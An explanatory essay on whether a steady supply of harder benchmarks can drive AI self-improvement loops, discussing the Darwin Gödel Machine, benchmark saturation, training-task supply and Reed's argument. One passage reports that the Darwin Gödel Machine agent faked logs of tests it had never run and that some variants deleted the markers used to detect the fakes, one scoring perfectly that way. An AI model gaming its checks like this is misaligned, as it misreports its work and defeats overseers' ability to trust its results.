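# Can a Succession of Benchmarks Replace Open-Endedness in AI Self-Improvement?

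## Self-improvement loops, benchmarks and open-endedness

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system changes itself or its successor, scores the result, and builds on the changes that look useful. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design more capable machines, and in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Because such proofs are almost never available for real software, working systems instead run the new version on some tasks and count how many it gets right.

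A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring answers, and most current loops use one to guide improvement. But a benchmark has a top score, which a system that keeps improving will eventually approach. Some people think this hardly matters because humans or AI systems can keep writing harder benchmarks. Others expect that writing benchmarks will slow the loop, or doubt that any series of fixed targets can replace an open-ended process.

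Loops also differ in what they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, from updates to its scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and changes to it are usually faster to make and easier to undo.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

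*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that edits only a coding agent's scaffold, the Python program that lets its language model read, write and run code. Since the scaffold is itself code, improving the agent is a coding task. The design assumes that an agent also gets better at modifying itself as it gets better at coding benchmarks. The starting agent was deliberately plain, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.

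The main benchmark was SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from a real issue that programmers had resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else, and the agent gets credit only if every test passes. These tests are the evaluator, a general term for the program, model or person that scores an AI system's output. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that software engineers had screened for fairness, and ran a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

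One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and writes up one general improvement in the form of a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code at all, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
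5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent.

The choice of parent follows a formula. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. The loop can still build on the weaker agent, but is about ten times less likely to. Having four children would cut the stronger agent's weight to 0.1, which shifts the search towards agents the loop has built on less often.

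The resulting edits were sensible engineering. The agent could now view a file by line range and replace a single string in it. It also began to make several attempts at a problem, have a model choose the best, and consider earlier attempts when writing new ones.

The underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run), the benchmark, and the rules for keeping agents in the archive and drawing parents from it all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that the model's abilities limit the whole system. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, points to another fixed part, the step that writes the improvement requests. The newer system can edit that step too, though its tasks still do not change.

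Over 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent, the score on a subset of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

These are 2025 results, and far stronger systems exist now. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a current setup, and its score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so those scores call for some caution. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, report that an agent built on the model GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE,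 using held-out tasks (ones that played no part in the search).

### Why a fixed benchmark stops guiding the loop

When a variant scores 20% on a benchmark, there is plenty of room to improve, and a useful edit clearly raises the score. After enough progress, every new variant in the loop may score 98 or 99 on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

Each score is an estimate, and another 100 tasks of the same difficulty would give a slightly different one. For an agent that solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is √(s(1 − s)/n). This is 1.4 points for the agent at 98 and 1.0 for the agent at 99, which gives about 1.7 points for the difference between them. By the usual convention, a difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it, which here means 3.4 points. The observed difference is 1 point, and even a perfect score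 would be only 2 points above 98.

More tasks would help, but a one-point gap at this level needs about 1,130 of them to meet the convention. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, so scoring each variant on 1,130 would cost about $6,600. Comparing the two agents task by task is more sensitive, since both face the same questions, but with so few failures, between one and three tasks would decide the result.

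Language models' outputs are also partly random, so a second run on the same tasks can produce a different score. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The library implements methods from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). In its analysis of a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

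This affects a loop more than a leaderboard because a loop scores so many candidates. Suppose 80 variants are equally good, each with a 98% chance of solving any task. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, about 11 of them would still get a perfect score by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents would barely distinguish such high scores anyway. If neither agent has children, it gives one at 99% less than a tenth of a percent more weight than one at 98%, and a separate rule excludes agents with perfect scores from the pool of parents. A steeper formula would separate 98% from 99%, but it would mostly amplify luck.

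This state is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models tie well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, because a better model may still pull away.

In the same study that reran the Darwin Gödel Machine, Ren and colleagues built ELITE, a loop that runs without benchmark scores. In each generation, the system proposes several improvements, implements each on its own copy of the same parent, reads the resulting programs, and writes a single descendant that merges the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the program runs and keeps the required structure. ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, about a point below the Darwin Gödel Machine's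 result. The researchers still needed a benchmark to find out that ELITE had worked, but the result shows that a loop can choose its edits without one, at least over this range and for code, which a model can inspect.

### Open-endedness, and the question it raises

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing things both new to an observer and learnable by that observer, with no fixed end. The usual example is biological evolution. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) contrasts evolution, which has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, with an ordinary machine-learning program, which is finished once it has solved its problem or failed to. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) turns the two conditions into a formal definition. Its example of a process that fails the definition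 is a television showing random noise, because once viewers have learnt what kind of noise it is, there is nothing new to learn from it. Whether a process is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could not learn from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject might find nothing new in it.

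Zhang and colleagues describe their machine's search as open-ended because it can branch from almost any agent in the archive, but its tasks are fixed. In their conclusion, they suggest a version that "co-evolves the target task distribution", so that the tasks change along with the agent. This version, which they did not build, would no longer tie self-improvement to a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes". In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues again list the fixed tasks as a limit on unbounded progress, and propose generating new tasks and curricula (ordered series of rising difficulty) to match what the agent can do. Iacob and colleagues instead let the evaluator improve. Their system includes an AI code reviewer that grades the coding agent's work. At intervals, a new reviewer replaces the current one if it agrees more closely with ground truth, a record of which code changes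 had been accepted or rejected.

A simpler remedy is to leave the self-improvement loop unchanged and replace the benchmark with a harder one whenever scores bunch up near the top. A succession of benchmarks might then do the job that Zhang and colleagues had in mind for co-evolving tasks. Swapping benchmarks is easy because the benchmark is one of the inputs to their algorithm. It is harder to have the next benchmark ready in time and to make sure it rewards something worth improving.

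### Measuring, selecting and training

People use benchmarks to measure progress, select self-edits, and train models. These uses have different requirements, so whether a succession of benchmarks is long enough depends on the use.

Measurement happens rarely, so grading can be slow or expensive, but it needs tasks that the system has not seen in training or during the search. In the Polyglot experiment, the loop judged its agents on 50 tasks, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The same best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that gap may come from which 50 tasks the researchers happened to draw, but choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that agent is.

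Selection means scoring every candidate, so the tasks have to take little compute. They also have to remain valid tests under a search that exploits any weakness in the scoring. The difficulty is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, reports that the agent sometimes faked logs of tests it had never run, so the researchers set the loop to raise a score for not faking them. Some variants removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect the fakes, and one got a perfect score that way.

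Selection can also let information from the tasks leak into the edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposed improvements saw the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of hard-coded answers. Iacob and colleagues avoid this by splitting each benchmark into three parts. They use results on the first part to inform the edits and results on the second to decide which agents to keep, and they don't use the third until the search is over.

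Training changes the model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. A common method is reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and error on automatically scored tasks. This requires many tasks, and once a model has trained on them, they no longer reliably measure its ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. In one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway, along with the software version that had introduced it. Such tasks may still be useful for training long after they stop being useful for evaluation.

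## The case that a steady supply of benchmarks is enough

No one seems to have published the whole argument that a succession of benchmarks can keep a self-improvement loop going. Its parts come from essays by AI researchers and by a company that sells training tasks, and most of those essays are about ordinary AI development, where people run the training. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

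1. Reach: a loop needs only a target somewhat beyond its present ability. (A target is whatever score the loop works to raise, and a benchmark is one kind.)
2. Climbing: current methods can make progress on almost any target that has a score.
3. Supply: someone can always set the next target.
4. Transfer: gains on one target help with others.

Suppose all four hold. The system improves on a target that it could partly meet from the start. Because the gains transfer, a harder target that was out of reach is now only difficult. Someone supplies that target and the cycle repeats, so the system never has to generate its own goals.

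People who reject this conclusion reject different premises. Those who think open-endedness is indispensable mostly dispute reach, because they doubt that a series of sensible next steps leads to abilities nobody has thought to test. Those who expect benchmark-writing to slow the loop dispute supply. Disagreements over how fast benchmarks saturate, what new ones cost, whether a target needs a ceiling, and whether AI systems can find or write good test questions also bear on supply. So does the question of whether supply matters in models of AI takeoff, a period when AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. Goodhart's law is an objection to climbing, since a higher score need not mean a better system. Critics of transfer point to systems that master one test and disappoint elsewhere, as some champion game-playing programs did.

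### How far beyond is "somewhat beyond"?

*How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* (Niederman, Yang and Erdil, 2026), a discussion among staff at the training-task company Mechanize, recommends tasks at the edge of what a model can do. Anyone could write a benchmark that tests whether GPT-5.5 can pick up a microphone, but the model would score zero every time and nobody would learn anything.

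Reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how wide that edge is. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, give 64 as the group size for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

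1 − p^64 − (1 − p)^64.

For a task that the model solves once in a hundred tries, this is about 47%. For a task it solves once in a thousand tries, it drops to 6%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model fails once in a thousand tries is just as uninformative. Since a task with a 1% success rate is still usable, the next target can be much harder than the last one, which makes it easier to supply.

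### Why almost any scored target looks climbable

Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025), an essay written while he was at OpenAI, makes the boldest claim for climbing benchmarks. Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment to practise in, and priors, or what the system knows before it practises. Researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then tried building environments out of games, websites and computer interfaces. Its agents became very good at the video game Dota, but they still could not use a computer, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another.

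The missing part was the priors, which came from training language models on huge amounts of text. At first, even these were not enough. CALM, Yao's early agent for text-based games, was built on a pretrained language model, but it still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. A person in an unfamiliar dungeon would work out that it is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest might contain one. Yao's remedy was to treat reasoning as an action the agent can take, like opening a chest. This should make learning harder, since there are endless possible thoughts and none of them changes the game. Yao's explanation for why it helps, which Yao admits is incomplete, is that pretraining has already taught the model which thoughts tend to be useful.

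The resulting recipe combines pretraining, scale and reasoning. Yao says it works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. He argues that a method designed for one task might improve performance on it by 5%, while OpenAI's next general reasoning model improves it by 30% without targeting that task. Harder benchmarks still appear, but the recipe solves them "increasingly soon". SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* offers some support from outside OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from further training of that model.

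Jason Wei, a colleague of Yao's at the time, explained why scored tasks in particular should give way. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. A novel diet is the reverse, since anyone can propose one and finding out whether it works takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The ideal task has five properties:

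- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- the score ranks solutions by degree.

Most benchmarks lack the last property because they mark each answer right or wrong, but averaging over many tasks makes up for this. A builder can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a maths problem or a thorough set of tests for a program in advance. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a similar view (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thinks a neural network can become extremely good at a verifiable task by practising, provided it can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward.

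Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei also points out that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, so this evidence comes mostly from tasks the law favours. The law also exempts impossible tasks, so it is hard to refute with a benchmark that stays unsolved. It supports climbing on targets that can be checked quickly and reliably, but gives much less support for climbing on other targets. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI far better at verifiable tasks than at others.

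### Yao's account makes supply the hard part

The practical argument for this view is that AI has long advanced through a succession of benchmarks. Yao describes a cycle in which researchers invent methods that climb benchmarks, then someone makes harder benchmarks. For most of that history, making benchmarks was the easier step, because people could score tasks humans already did, such as translation or chess. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first succeeded on a translation benchmark called WMT'14. That ordinary benchmark was enough to bring out a method that turned out to be useful almost everywhere. Yao counts over 160,000 citations for the Transformer paper and about 1,300 for the benchmark's report.

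More recently, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went through the whole cycle in a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Companies stopped reporting MMLU scores, and the field turned to harder tests.

This is good evidence that outside targets can guide research for decades. It is weaker evidence about a self-improvement loop, because the people trying to raise benchmark scores also invented the methods and could drop a benchmark that seemed unproductive. A loop has to invent its own methods, and someone still has to notice when its target is no longer worthwhile.

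Yao thinks this last job is now the difficult one. If a standard recipe raises scores on each new benchmark soon after it appears, the most important decision is which benchmarks to give it. Yao worries that AI had beaten world champions and passed bar exams without visibly changing the economy, at least as of April 2025. People naturally respond to a saturated exam by writing a harder one, which may only widen the gap between scores and usefulness.

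Yao's essay gives two examples of how benchmarks differ from real work. In a benchmark, an agent usually receives a task and completes it without further input, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Benchmarks also treat tasks as independent. A software engineer gets better at fixing a codebase as it becomes familiar, but an agent tested on 500 separate tasks has no reason to remember earlier ones. Yao therefore proposes a new cycle in which people devise evaluations closer to real use, then solve them with the recipe or with additions to it.

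That is still a succession of targets, so Yao is closer to this view than to the open-endedness camp. But the essay also makes the position harder to defend. The faster models master each target, the sooner a new one is needed, so progress makes the supply harder to maintain. Yao also wants new evaluations because they would defeat the existing recipe and force people to invent new methods, which suggests that the recipe works reliably only on targets that share the old assumptions.

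### Mechanize's case for building targets at scale

The most detailed plan for supplying targets comes from Mechanize, which describes its business as building reinforcement learning environments and selling them to leading AI labs. Each environment simulates a piece of work, such as debugging an application, and scores it automatically. Niederman and colleagues point out that an environment has the same parts as a benchmark: a prompt, a setting to act in and a grader. Mechanize gains if labs believe that good environments are scarce, valuable and possible to make, and its essays end by advertising for engineers.

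*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* that Google had completed a deal to hire the firm's talent, and that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

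Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how much practice material a large training run would need. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them all. The reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Scaling that up a thousandfold, to match the largest pretraining budgets, would require tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years, if models reused each task as often as R1 did. Given the uncertainty, they round this to 10,000 years, which they say is about the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. These figures measure the time needed to do the tasks, and writing them could take far less time.

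To get that much material, the essay proposes "replication training", in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The original program's behavior provides the right answers, and there is a great deal of software to copy. The essay concedes that thorough tests remain hard to write and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of a program.

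Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that interactive environments should stay useful longer than fixed datasets, just as a good game interests both beginners and experts. But they think full-time specialists must build these environments, since a simple scoring script could not measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. They call those specialists' knowledge the bottleneck to further progress.

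The firm argues for paying well for tasks because computing is expensive. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts at a task, each producing 500,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) at $15 per million. The computing then costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task five times. Saving money on the task would waste that computing, so in August 2025 they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Later discussion by Niederman and colleagues only partly fits this prediction. They describe labs buying cheaper training tasks in very large quantities and paying more per task for evaluations, where researchers need less noise.

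The same discussion shows that the supply is getting harder to maintain. A year earlier, a builder could make tasks the way SWE-bench did, from public code changes and their tests, because models still struggled to follow exact instructions. Models have now outgrown many such tasks. Where the old tests require details that the task doesn't state, like the `edit_only` parameter in SWE-bench Verified, training also rewards the model for guessing those details and for neglecting whatever the tests don't check.

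### Human suppliers and AI suppliers

In the human version of the argument, people write the benchmarks and AI systems improve on them. This version is most convincing for measurement. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (jxzhangjhu, 2026) says that benchmarks for agents usually have a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. People can also use existing judges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official graders marked AI solutions. Such grading suits measurement but would be far too slow for selection.

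In the AI version, AI systems also write the targets. The two versions already overlap. Mechanize tells applicants that AI does part of its task creation and that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents. *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* (andersonbcdefg) predicts that the human role will be temporary. In its account, each environment is a step that loses its value once models have the skill and can produce unlimited cheap data to teach it.

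That covers skills models already have, but reach requires a target beyond them. Wei's asymmetry offers a way to provide one, since a system may be able to set and check a task it cannot do. Mechanize's GBA Eval is a good example, though people built it. It gives a model 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The same game and the same button presses always produce the same pictures, so a grader can compare the model's program with a correct one. Models could consult the correct program while they worked, but most only checked that games started. Their programs started games well but ran them badly once someone began to play. An AI task-writer could build similar tests from other existing software without being able to write that software.

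An AI that writes the tasks would have more trouble where quality depends on people. Niederman and colleagues say simulated users tend to do the same few things, while real users do things like paste a whole document into a password box. Using an AI also concedes part of the original claim. If the task-writer is a separate system that doesn't change, the loop's goals still come from outside. But if it improves along with the loop, the arrangement is close to the co-evolving tasks that Zhang and colleagues proposed for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

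### How much transfer the argument needs

Mechanize expects varied training to produce skills that transfer to new tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games of Go, with GPT-3, which learned from text. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code. Barnett and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning across thousands of different environments will produce systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, as training on varied text did for language models. They were extrapolating from pretraining, and said that reinforcement learning at the time generalised poorly.

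Wei's main example shows how climbing can succeed without transfer. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Wei describes this as overfitting to a single problem, which does no harm when the solution is valuable in itself. A loop that only collected such solutions would not get better at finding new ones.

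A self-improvement loop could work with less transfer than Mechanize hopes for, because the gains only have to carry over to the work of improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this narrower transfer, from coding tasks to editing its own code. However, such a loop may become very good at software and not much else. Barnett and colleagues similarly doubt that replication training, even if it works, would lead to the full automation of labour. They suspect that the resulting systems would "still fall short of the open-ended abilities that humans possess", particularly in management and in planning outside software.

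## The case that supplying the benchmarks limits the loop

The argument for a succession of benchmarks assumes that someone can always set the next target. Some researchers accept that outside targets can drive a loop but expect good targets to arrive too slowly, or those available to be too poor. The loop would then progress only as fast as someone could make good targets, however quickly it wrote and tested its own changes.

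### The "problem problem"

The worry predates today's language models. In the 2019 DeepMind paper *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call it the "problem problem", which their glossary defines as "the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting adaptive environments" for research. They had in mind simulated 3D worlds where an agent learned to get through a maze or forage for food.

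Leibo and colleagues illustrate the limit with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. They think the same is true of any agent that learns alone, because it can only become as clever as its environments require. Making it cleverer means building more environments, of greater variety and complexity, which they compare to designing video games. They thought this work was already holding research back in 2019.

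As a way out, Leibo and colleagues propose adding a second player with white stones. The game then becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia because each player's improvement gives the other a new problem. They call a series of challenges that arises this way an autocurriculum. They suggest that life solved its own problem problem like this, since every species is part of the environment of others. Early photosynthesisers, for example, produced most of the oxygen that later organisms evolved to depend on.

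They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would produce enough variety to solve the problem for AI. Competitors can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and keep relearning what they have forgotten. Humans may have escaped this because culture preserves old solutions for so long.

The problem problem was originally mostly a shortage of labour. Researchers could easily tell whether an agent had got through a maze, but they had to build the maze themselves. Coding agents now do some of that building, as Mechanize's account of its own work shows. But people also want language models to do things like write research papers and advise on strategy, where it is much harder to tell whether the result is good.

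### Evaluation as the shared weak point

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and find this second difficulty in every kind of loop they cover. They argue that a loop can improve only as far as the signal it uses in place of human judgment is reliable. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and degrades where it can't.

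The survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement. An open-ended system also changes the criteria or how it improves, with no fixed external standard. "Open-ended" here concerns who controls the criteria, while the definition by Hughes and colleagues concerns whether the results stay new and learnable. Nearly all the surveyed papers study bounded loops. A succession of benchmarks falls between the two categories because the loop is bounded while each benchmark is in use, but someone then changes the benchmark.

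Chen and colleagues rank the signals a loop can use from most to least reliable:

- formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, which do not accept a false proof;
- execution feedback, such as software tests and benchmarks, which is reliable but incomplete, so that systems eventually game any fixed set;
- learned judges, which are models that grade other models' work and are limited by their own competence;
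- intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in its answer, which cost the least and are the easiest to game.

Researchers have demonstrated less self-improvement in loops that get their signal from further down this list. The Mirror Loop study, one of the experiments in the survey, tested the bottom of the list. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check, and informational change per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

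Another surveyed study, ResearchArena, had coding agents do research and write it up. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviews that also covered the code and results showed that these scores were too high. A loop trained on manuscript-only reviews would learn to write papers that read well.

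Chen and colleagues call the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Almost three quarters of the papers they cover appeared in 2026, and they can see industrial work only when companies publish it. They also suspect that researchers choose topics where results are easy to check, which would produce more successes there anyway. A reliable evaluator also isn't always enough. In one study of models trained to write code, performance rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the pass-or-fail reward was accurate throughout.

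The survey concludes that loops fed only their own output degrade, but that no practical system has to work that way, and that nobody knows how little outside signal is enough. That amount is the most important number for a loop's pace. Supplying fresh human judgments would hardly slow a loop that needed them once a year, but it would limit the speed of one that needed them for every hundredth candidate.

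One system in the survey suggests that even limited external feedback can help a great deal. A-Evolve-Training ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, ran them, and decided which to keep. Partway through, its internal metric kept reaching record highs while its external score stayed flat. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. The external score revealed that the internal metric was a bad target without having to guide every step, though people had still chosen the objective and the range of things to try.

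Choosing the objective may be the harder part. Chen and colleagues point out that people can test whether a model judges research proposals well. SoundnessBench tested this with 1,099 proposals and found twelve leading models too optimistic. But no ranking of evaluators can show that a loop is working on a question it should have dropped. The survey calls this failure frame lock-in, and a loop cannot detect it by its own criteria. A new benchmark can fix it only if whoever supplies the benchmark has noticed that the old question is no longer worth pursuing.

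### Reed's argument that good targets come from the world

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) responds to the idea that once AI systems automate AI research, superintelligence in every field will quickly follow, perhaps without the systems leaving the data centre. Reed thinks such an isolated system would keep improving on its benchmarks but only seem to approach superintelligence. The essay describes its own claims as "bombastic", but its reasoning is clear enough to examine one premise at a time.

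**Skill needs practice.** Reed supports this premise by pointing to how uneven AI abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while they were still far from able to practise law, and they still lost at tic-tac-toe. Reed also cites Mechanize's description of making training environments, in which one engineer spends a week on one observed failure of a leading model. If every ability takes that much work, there is no reason for the unevenness to end when AI takes over the research. Reed concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this, and the premise depends on how much practice at some tasks helps with others.

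**Most practice data does not exist.** The internet is full of writing about most kinds of work, but it seldom records the work being done. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. A model trained on that advice learns to write plausible advice rather than to win. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself. To show how much is missing for other kinds of work, Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

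This premise does not distinguish data that nobody has recorded from data that AI companies do not own. Reed is confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Yet Reed later advises organisations that hold valuable data to use their bargaining power, and says that Ukraine is already doing so. If so, some of the relevant data exists, and an AI company could make a deal to get it.

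**Simulation cannot supply it.** The first of Reed's two reasons is that a system practising in a simulation has no ground truth for checking whether it is improving. Reed says that the projects' human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Maintainers' records of what they accepted offer a partial remedy for software, and Iacob and colleagues used such records to choose better AI reviewers. It is harder to see what records would help with Reed's other example, a benchmark for becoming president of the United States.

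The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Whether a product is good depends on the preferences of millions of people, which become known only when people act on them. No simulator, however intelligent, can look up choices that customers have not made yet. Reed calls this reason more fundamental but also more speculative.

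The argument is good for restaurants, elections and negotiations, but much weaker for two achievements that Reed doubts are possible in an isolated data centre, curing Alzheimer's disease and designing mosquito-sized drones. Whether a drug works depends on biology. Researchers still have to run experiments to find out, but they can do that in laboratories and clinical trials without putting AI into thousands of businesses. A simulated market might also be useful for practice if it usually ranked good plans above bad ones, although a loop that searched hard enough would find the cases where the ranking was wrong.

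**So deployment must supply it.** If the first three premises hold, AI companies have to put their models to work throughout the economy and persuade customers to share what happens. Reed allows one alternative in a footnote. A company could recreate parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but Reed expects that to be slow and expensive too.

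### Slow supply or the wrong kind of target?

Reed makes both complaints. The SWE-bench example is about a poor target, and the argument from markets is about a good target that arrives late. But Reed still relies on targets, because the essay's preferred evaluators are the voter, the customer and the bottom line, and votes and profits are scores. On this account, a loop could improve at running restaurants by opening some, waiting to see their profits, and trying to raise them.

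The wait for results matters more as the rest of the loop speeds up. Suppose AI researchers take one week to produce a new version of a system, and 13 weeks of trading are needed to tell whether it runs a restaurant better. That allows about 3.7 rounds a year. Making the research ten times faster raises this to only about 4.0. Opening a thousand restaurants at once would let the company compare many versions and trust the results more, but each round would still take 13 weeks of trading. The company could avoid some of the delay by using a faster, rougher score between real trials, as A-Evolve-Training did with its internal metric. The time saved would depend on how soon the rough score stops matching the results of real trials.

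In one footnote, Reed comes closer to the view that fixed targets are the wrong approach. He credits the writer Herbie Bradley with the idea that deploying AI may change which tasks the economy needs done. Any benchmark written beforehand would then describe an economy that no longer exists. Reed raises this only as a possibility, and the main argument doesn't depend on it.

A larger gap in the argument is that a self-improvement loop has to be good at improving AI, not at running restaurants, and improving AI mostly means writing code and running experiments on computers. Reed accepts that coding is a clear exception, since a company like Anthropic is its own customer and sees at once whether its model's code is useful. So the argument gives little reason to expect the loop itself to slow down, and more reason to expect its products to be much better at AI research than at most other things.

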